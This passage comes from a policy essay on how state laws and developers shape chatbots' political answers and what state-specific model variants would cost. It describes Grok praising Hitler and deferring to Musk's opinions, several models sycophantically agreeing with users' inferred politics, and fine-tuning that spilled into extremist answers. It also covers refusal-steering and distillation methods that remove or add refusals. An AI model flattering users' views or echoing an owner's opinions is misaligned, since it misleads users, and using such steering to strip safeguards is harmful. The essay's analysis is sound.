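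There is even less evidence that state mandates caused the changes. OpenAI received Missouri's letter in July 2025, but its post that month doesn't mention Missouri or any law. The feedback sessions had begun before the letter arrived. When describing their political bias tests, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives a state law as a reason for them.

Anthropic's September 2026 system card says that the company's compliance framework for severe risks covers a state law, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), but the card's section on political bias doesn't name any state. xAI named a state law when it sued Colorado, but that law didn't regulate a chatbot's political opinions.

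Developers also have legal and commercial reasons not to name a state. A company that said it had changed its model's political answers to satisfy Missouri would invite demands from other attorneys general and might upset customers who disagreed with Missouri. Developers' silence therefore doesn't prove that state pressure had no effect.

### Do models now say less?

The available figures suggest that refusals to answer political questions have stayed low or fallen as states have made more demands, and that models often present more than one side. If developers were building a common-denominator model, one that avoids whatever any state might object to, refusals should have risen. Textbook publishers took that approach when they adopted the guidelines Ravitch described.

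Differences between chatbots and textbooks help explain this. Students rarely notice when a publisher leaves out a topic, but chatbot users notice a refusal immediately because they have just asked about the topic. They can then try a competitor's model. Textbooks also have limited space, while a chatbot can easily add a paragraph for the other side.

Models now express fewer opinions of their own. Anthropic trains Claude not to offer personal opinions on subjects such as abortion and gun control, and OpenAI penalizes political opinions that a model presents as its own. A model that followed either rule would probably explain how different people might rank recent presidents on antisemitism without choosing a ranking itself. This would give officials in Missouri less reason to complain, as well as officials in a state who preferred a different president.

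Developers also restrict some political uses for everyone. OpenAI bans using its products for large-scale campaign messages for or against a candidate, a party or a ballot measure. One of the traits Anthropic has used in training Claude is not producing rhetoric for political advertisements or propaganda. These limits apply to both parties, and users can still ask about the same issues.

A developer can have one national policy of presenting both sides only while states accept it. Anthropic wants Claude to give several perspectives when people lack "empirical or moral consensus", but states may disagree about whether a consensus exists. One state might object if a model presented doubts about human-caused climate change as a reasonable view, and another might object if it didn't. No state has yet passed a law that would force a developer to choose between these positions.

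## Changing one model's answers by country or state

OpenAI and Anthropic each give users in every state the same political defaults, but they could give Texans and Californians different ones. The methods for making a state version range from adding a paragraph of instructions to training a new model. How practical it is to vary a model by state depends on the cost and reliability of these methods.

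### What a state variant costs

The table lists the main methods, cheapest first. The times are rough estimates for a developer that already has a national model, and they don't include testing.

| Method | Time to make | How firmly the change holds | Effect on other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt for one state | Minutes to days | Loosely, especially in long conversations | Usually small, but a badly chosen sentence can do wide damage |
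| Output filter | Days to weeks | Firmly, for content a program can recognize | None on the model, though it blocks some harmless text |
| Adapter (a small add-on to the model) | Minutes to days | Fairly firmly | Can shift answers to other groups and topics |
| Separate post-training | Weeks to months | Firmly | Can shift answers on many topics |
| Separate model | Many months | Most firmly | Any answer may differ |

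For a state system prompt, the developer's software estimates the user's state and adds that state's instructions to the conversation. A few hundred extra words cost a fraction of a cent each time. The instructions have to be specific, because a model given only the name of a place doesn't reliably reflect the values of the people there.

*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker et al., 2026) tested this with 101 questions from the World Values Survey, which polls people in many countries on subjects such as religion, work and democracy. It measured the distance between a model's answers and a country's real answers on a scale from 0 to 1. Without the user's country, GPT-5.4's average distance was 0.343. Stating the country changed the model's answers by 0.166 on average but brought them only 0.007 closer to the country's, because shifts toward the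 real answers and shifts away from them nearly canceled out.

GPT-5.4 did better, with answers 0.073 closer to national opinion, when the researchers asked it to predict how someone from the country would answer. The model evidently had more information about national opinion than it used when it was told only where the user was from. A developer could write a more explicit instruction than the one in this test, but would first have to decide what Texan values are.

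DeepSeek's online service is an example of output filtering. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* found that the service sometimes returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of answering a politically sensitive prompt.

An adapter changes the model itself. In the most common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the developer freezes the model's existing weights and trains a small set of extra numbers that modify the effect of those weights. The developer can then load the adapter for users in one state and leave it off for everyone else.

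*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) shows that bringing a model's answers closer to those of particular groups can be inexpensive. Czolgowski and Iyasele compared models' survey answers with those of 63 groups of people in the United States, Poland and China, defined by country, sex, age and education. They then trained adapters on the five groups that each model represented worst. The training used fewer than 1,200 examples and took under 15 minutes on a single graphics processor, which would cost about a dollar to rent for that time. For Bielik, a Polish model, the adapter reduced the mismatch by 16.8%, with improvements for all five groups.

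However, the training made Bielik represent other groups less well. The group it represented worst changed from older Americans to older Chinese people. Bielik is also much smaller than the leading commercial models, which would take more computing power to adapt.

The effects of further training can also spread from one topic to another. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) trained one version of GPT-4.1 on right-leaning answers to 200 economics questions and another on left-leaning answers, all in dry academic prose that did not mention parties or politicians. The first model moved right on subjects such as criminal justice and the environment, and the second moved left. When asked leading questions, the right-leaning model linked race to intelligence and the left-leaning one defended political violence. Neither model became significantly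 worse at mathematics, so a routine check of their abilities would not have revealed the change.

In another experiment, directly relevant to state employment rules, they trained the model on just 50 workplace answers written in the style of a human resources consultant who stresses systemic causes and compliance. Its answers on unrelated subjects shifted left about 90% as far as those of the left-leaning economics model. A developer that trained a hiring assistant to suit Illinois's employment rules could therefore also change its answers about policing.

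When Graham and colleagues put five of the economics answers in GPT-4.1's system prompt instead of training on them, the model's economics answers changed almost as much, but its answers on other topics moved less. Mixing ordinary training data with the economics answers also reduced this spillover, although the left-leaning model kept about half of its shift. For a state that objects to answers on a single subject, a prompt may be safer than training as well as cheaper.

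Developers can also steer a model by adjusting its internal signals while it runs, without retraining it. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) tried this with cultural values and found that a key constraint was entanglement, where changing one value also shifts others. For example, making a model more traditional about religion might also change its answers about the family.

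Testing would add much more to the cost. Running Anthropic's 1,350 pairs of political prompts on fifty state versions of a model would produce 135,000 answers each time. Computers can grade most of these, but staff would still have to investigate surprising results.

Suppose one prompt-based variant costs $2 million a year in engineering, legal work and testing, compared with at least $20 million in the earlier example. A developer with $10 billion in national revenue would then prefer to make a variant for a state with 0.5% of the market whenever restricting the national model would cost more than about 0.02% of that revenue. By this measure, language models are more divisible than cars or pork, as long as a prompt is enough to satisfy the law.

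### Grok's system prompt in 2025

xAI showed how quickly a developer can change a chatbot's politics, and how easily the change can go wrong. In February 2025, X users discovered that an update to Grok's system prompt had briefly stopped the chatbot from naming Elon Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. xAI blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI, Platformer reported.

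Some changes to Grok followed Musk's own complaints. When Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilization, Musk said he would "fix that by morning", according to WUSF (2025). Grok's answer then changed to low fertility rates, which matched Musk's view.

xAI's changes to Grok's system prompt could shift its answers overnight, but not all of them moved in the direction Musk wanted. The *New York Times* measured the effect with 41 questions from a political survey. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* explains that reporters recreated earlier versions of Grok by applying the system prompts xAI had used at different times. By July 11, answers to more than half the questions had moved right, particularly on government and the economy. But about a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according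 to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025).

That July the system prompt also told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect statements. On July 8 the chatbot praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologized and blamed the prompt, not the underlying model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior*. The company said an outdated instruction had led Grok to copy the tone of posts on X, including extremist ones. The episode lasted 16 hours, according to Wccftech. heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* reports that the first fix moved Grok's answers sharply to the left and that xAI reversed the shift within days.

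Grok 4, released the same month, sometimes answered the question "What do you think?" by searching for what Musk or xAI had said and following that. The programmer Simon Willison found that xAI responded by adding a line to the prompt telling Grok to rely on independent analysis. A model told it was the Texas version might similarly try to guess what Texas officials wanted to hear.

xAI was maintaining one public chatbot when these things happened. A developer with fifty state prompts would have fifty chances to make such a mistake, and fewer people would be using each version and noticing the fault.

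### OpenAI's rules for localization

OpenAI has published the clearest rules on how a model may vary by place. Its OpenAI for Countries program works with national governments, many of which want AI that fits their language, laws and culture but can't afford to build a leading model. The program planned ten projects for its first phase. One pilot adapts ChatGPT for students in Estonia by adding the local curriculum and teaching methods.

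OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) says that localization may affect ChatGPT's language or tone but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". An Estonian student who asks about the Soviet occupation of 1940 could get examples from a local textbook, but should get the same account of who invaded whom as a student in Ohio.

If a law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, OpenAI promises to tell the user in each affected answer what type of information is missing and why. It also promises to identify anything a government makes it add. Some limits apply to every customer, including governments, such as bans on using the models for persecution, mass surveillance or discouraging people from taking part in civic life.

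OpenAI wrote this policy with countries in mind, but it covers ChatGPT everywhere, so it would presumably apply to an American state too. If Florida required ChatGPT to omit a topic, Floridians would see a notice about the omission every time they asked about it. Students whose textbooks left out evolution got no such notice. The notices would embarrass some legislators and help OpenAI defend itself against a charge of undisclosed steering, which the FTC proposes to treat as deception.

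The policy is less clear about questions without factual answers. OpenAI says local versions should reflect "cultural norms and values", and ranking presidents or judging gun control depends more on values than on facts. ChatGPT's general objectivity rule would still discourage it from taking a state's side. But the commitments on omissions and balance cover OpenAI's own consumer products, so a state agency that built a chatbot on an OpenAI model might have more freedom.

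### Chinese models at home and abroad

China's government has far more power over developers than any American state, because it can stop a company from releasing a model. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites subversion or separatism. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment before release.

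Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. With prompts in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused far more often than the others:

| Model | Share of questions refused |
|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 60% |
| DeepSeek | 36% |
| Ernie Bot | 32% |
| ChatGLM | 10% |
| Five models from outside China | 0% to 2.8% |

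The Chinese models also tended to give more answers that were completely wrong. One model's answer described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

Pan and Xu's study is observational, so it can't prove that the rules caused the refusals, but two patterns suggest they did. The gap between Chinese and foreign models was much smaller on less sensitive topics, and ChatGLM, which refused least, was the only Chinese model in the study released before the rules took effect.

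Some of the restrictions are in the software around a model, like DeepSeek's error message, while others are in the weights. *R1dacted* (2025) found that DeepSeek's R1 model refused political questions or gave stock praise of China even when people ran it on their own computers. The difference matters outside China because, as *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) explains, a restriction in a company's online service affects only that service, but one in the weights goes with every copy of the model.

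A restriction in the weights can still depend on the user's language. The U.S. government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model with public weights. Its answers to questions in Chinese matched about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, compared with only 7% for questions in English. Developers can't use language to give Texans and Californians different answers, because both mostly write in English.

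People outside China can remove some of the restrictions. *Refusal Steering* (2025) reduced refusals of political questions from 92% to 24% in a Qwen model, made by the Chinese company Alibaba. The model still scored 99% on a test of resistance to harmful requests. The same technique can add refusals on chosen topics, so a developer could use it to make a model more restrictive for one state.

Removing a slant from the answers that remain is harder. In *Guided Intelligence*, Colville, Yang and colleagues tested models from ten companies, including firms that had built products on the weights of Chinese models. No model was completely free of what the Chinese government calls "guidance", the shaping of public opinion through selective emphasis. Versions of DeepSeek that outsiders had "uncensored" still gave guided answers.

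A more recent experiment by CTGT, an AI company in San Francisco, had a different result. The company trained a new model on the outputs of a DeepSeek model, a process called distillation. DeepSeek's model answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China, but the new model answered that the evidence showed they existed. CTGT studied only one pair of models, as Albergotti (2026) notes in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*. The two findings may be compatible, because CTGT's model was trained on another model's answers, with a focus on finance, while many of the products Colville and colleagues tested reused Chinese weights directly.

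If an American state required a change to the weights of a publicly released model, that change would reach people who downloaded the model in other states and countries. Some could partly undo the change, but most would probably use the model as released.

### Do chatbots already answer differently by state?

No major developer appears to vary its model's general answers on disputed questions by American state, but some adapt other things to state laws, such as their terms of use. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that Meta's AI terms forbid users to upload images of people in Illinois or Texas unless they can legally consent on those people's behalf. Both states have strict laws on biometric data such as face scans.

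Chatbots also localize shopping advice. *How AI Answers Change by State*, by Ricardo Batista, describes a July 2026 test by cloro, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI answers. Cloro sent questions such as "Where can I finance a Chevrolet vehicle near me?" to five services through internet connections in six states. ChatGPT recommended different dealers in each state, and on average only 27% of the sources in its state answers also appeared in its answers to the same questions with no state specified. Developers therefore already have a way to adapt answers by state, although the test included no political questions.

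In published audits, no one appears to have told chatbots that a user lives in Texas or California and then compared their political answers. The closest studies vary the user's country, language or politics.

Whitebox, an Israeli company, sent ChatGPT the same questions about Israel from four countries. Ynet's *Ask ChatGPT about Israel* reports that the answers were broadly similar but differed in tone and framing. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* describes an audit of GPT-5.5's answers about politics in 38 countries. The less open a country's media, the more often answers in its language were kinder to those in power than answers in English. This could happen without OpenAI intending it, because a model that learns from a controlled press can absorb its slant.

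The user's politics can have a larger effect. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 conversations in which scripted users revealed their political views through small talk, asked a question and then pressed for a direct answer. On abortion, the systems behaved very differently:

- OpenAI's GPT took a position and tended to agree with whoever was asking.
- Google's Gemma declined to take a position with anyone.
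- Claude took a position with 35% of strongly conservative users and almost nobody else, but did not adopt their views.
- Grok agreed with conservatives and gave liberals centrist answers.

Five of the six systems gave firm answers to everyone on climate change and Nazism. But on abortion, a single national model could give two users different answers. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), six models leaned left on standard questionnaires, but their answers shifted strongly when the prompt described the user as a conservative Republican. A state official and a researcher who ask a chatbot the same questions may therefore get different results.

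A model might treat a user's state as a clue to the user's politics, though a much weaker one than a stated opinion. To test this, an auditor could use Timoneda's method and change only the user's hometown, say from Lubbock, Texas, to Oakland, California. The auditor would have to leave out questions whose correct answer depends on state law, such as whether abortion is legal where the user lives, because a model should answer those differently even if its values stay the same.

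### Why state variants are difficult to run

A state variant works only if the developer knows where the user is. Websites usually estimate this from the internet connection, and the estimates can be wrong. In one of cloro's California tests, Microsoft's Copilot recommended banks in another region. When Bluesky blocked access in Mississippi, it also cut off people outside the state. If a developer placed 2% of 10 million Texas users in the wrong state, 200,000 would get another state's version.

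Even a correct location may not settle which law applies. A Texan might start a conversation at home and continue it on a trip to Denver, and some laws protect a state's residents wherever they are. If the chatbot's instructions changed halfway through the conversation, it could contradict itself. People who dislike their state's version could use a VPN to get another one.

Varying answers by state is harder when a developer's customers are businesses. An airline might use one model to answer customers in all fifty states. The developer would see requests from the airline's servers, perhaps in Virginia, and not from the passengers' phones, so the airline would have to tell the developer each passenger's state or apply the local rules itself. A company with employees in ten states might also not want a shared writing assistant to give them ten different answers.

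The developer of an open-weight model has even less control. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can't recall them, as Just Security points out about Chinese models. The developer also can't ensure that people in Idaho use an Idaho adapter. A law that held such a developer responsible for every copy would push it to release one cautious version for everyone or keep its weights private.

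Public reaction may be the greatest obstacle. Dana Goldstein had to read thousands of pages to compare the two states' textbooks, but two friends in Dallas and Los Angeles could compare a chatbot's answers in a minute and post the screenshots. Conservatives and liberals could both accuse the company of telling people what their governments wanted them to hear. A developer that advertises its model as honest or objective would find the differences hard to explain, even if it could defend each answer. The $2 million estimate above excludes the cost of such a reaction, which could be many times larger.

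### The case for state variants

Giving each state its own version of a model would limit that state's rules to the people who can vote for its legislators. A developer that changes its national model to satisfy Texas also imposes the Texas rule on Oregonians, who, unlike Texans, cannot vote out the legislators responsible for it.

Variants could also correct a bias toward national politics. *Generative AI and the Nationalization of US Politics* finds this bias in AI-generated content about individual states and argues that it weakens American federalism. Someone who asks about an election for governor may need to know more about water rights or school funding than about the president. But a single model can provide that information for every state without adopting any state's political values.

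Researchers in pluralistic alignment try to build AI that serves people who disagree. One approach is to have a model present all the reasonable views on a question, much as OpenAI and Anthropic try to do. Another is to make the model steerable, so that it can answer according to the values of the group it serves. Wedgwood and colleagues' results suggest that current models do this poorly when given only the user's country. The models did better on religion and gender roles than on trust in institutions and democracy.

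Building a model locally doesn't guarantee that it will reflect local opinion either. Czolgowski and Iyasele compared three models with people in three countries, and the worst match was between Qwen, the Chinese model, and Chinese people. Qwen was the smallest of the three, which may explain part of the result. A state that adapted an open model for its schools could have the same problem.

Any state version would also have to serve many people who disagree with the state's majority, as the textbook disputes showed. In the 2024 presidential election, about 42% of Texas voters chose Kamala Harris and about 38% of California voters chose Donald Trump.

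A developer could instead let each user choose. Answers could then vary within a state, and the developer wouldn't need to know where anyone lived. ChatGPT already accepts custom instructions and remembers past conversations, and *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) found that it inferred users' political views from these and used those views to tailor answers on other subjects. But people could end up hearing only what they already believe. Sarah Cen, who helped run a large study of chatbots during the 2024 election, told Fortune (2025) that it could be better for a model to start with a fairly generic political answer and add detail as the conversation continues.

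Individual settings also wouldn't satisfy every state, because a legislature that considers an answer harmful will not accept a setting that lets residents choose it. Idaho's bill would have restricted what a vendor could sell to state agencies, whatever the agencies' employees preferred, and the companion chatbot laws protect minors who might want to turn the protections off.
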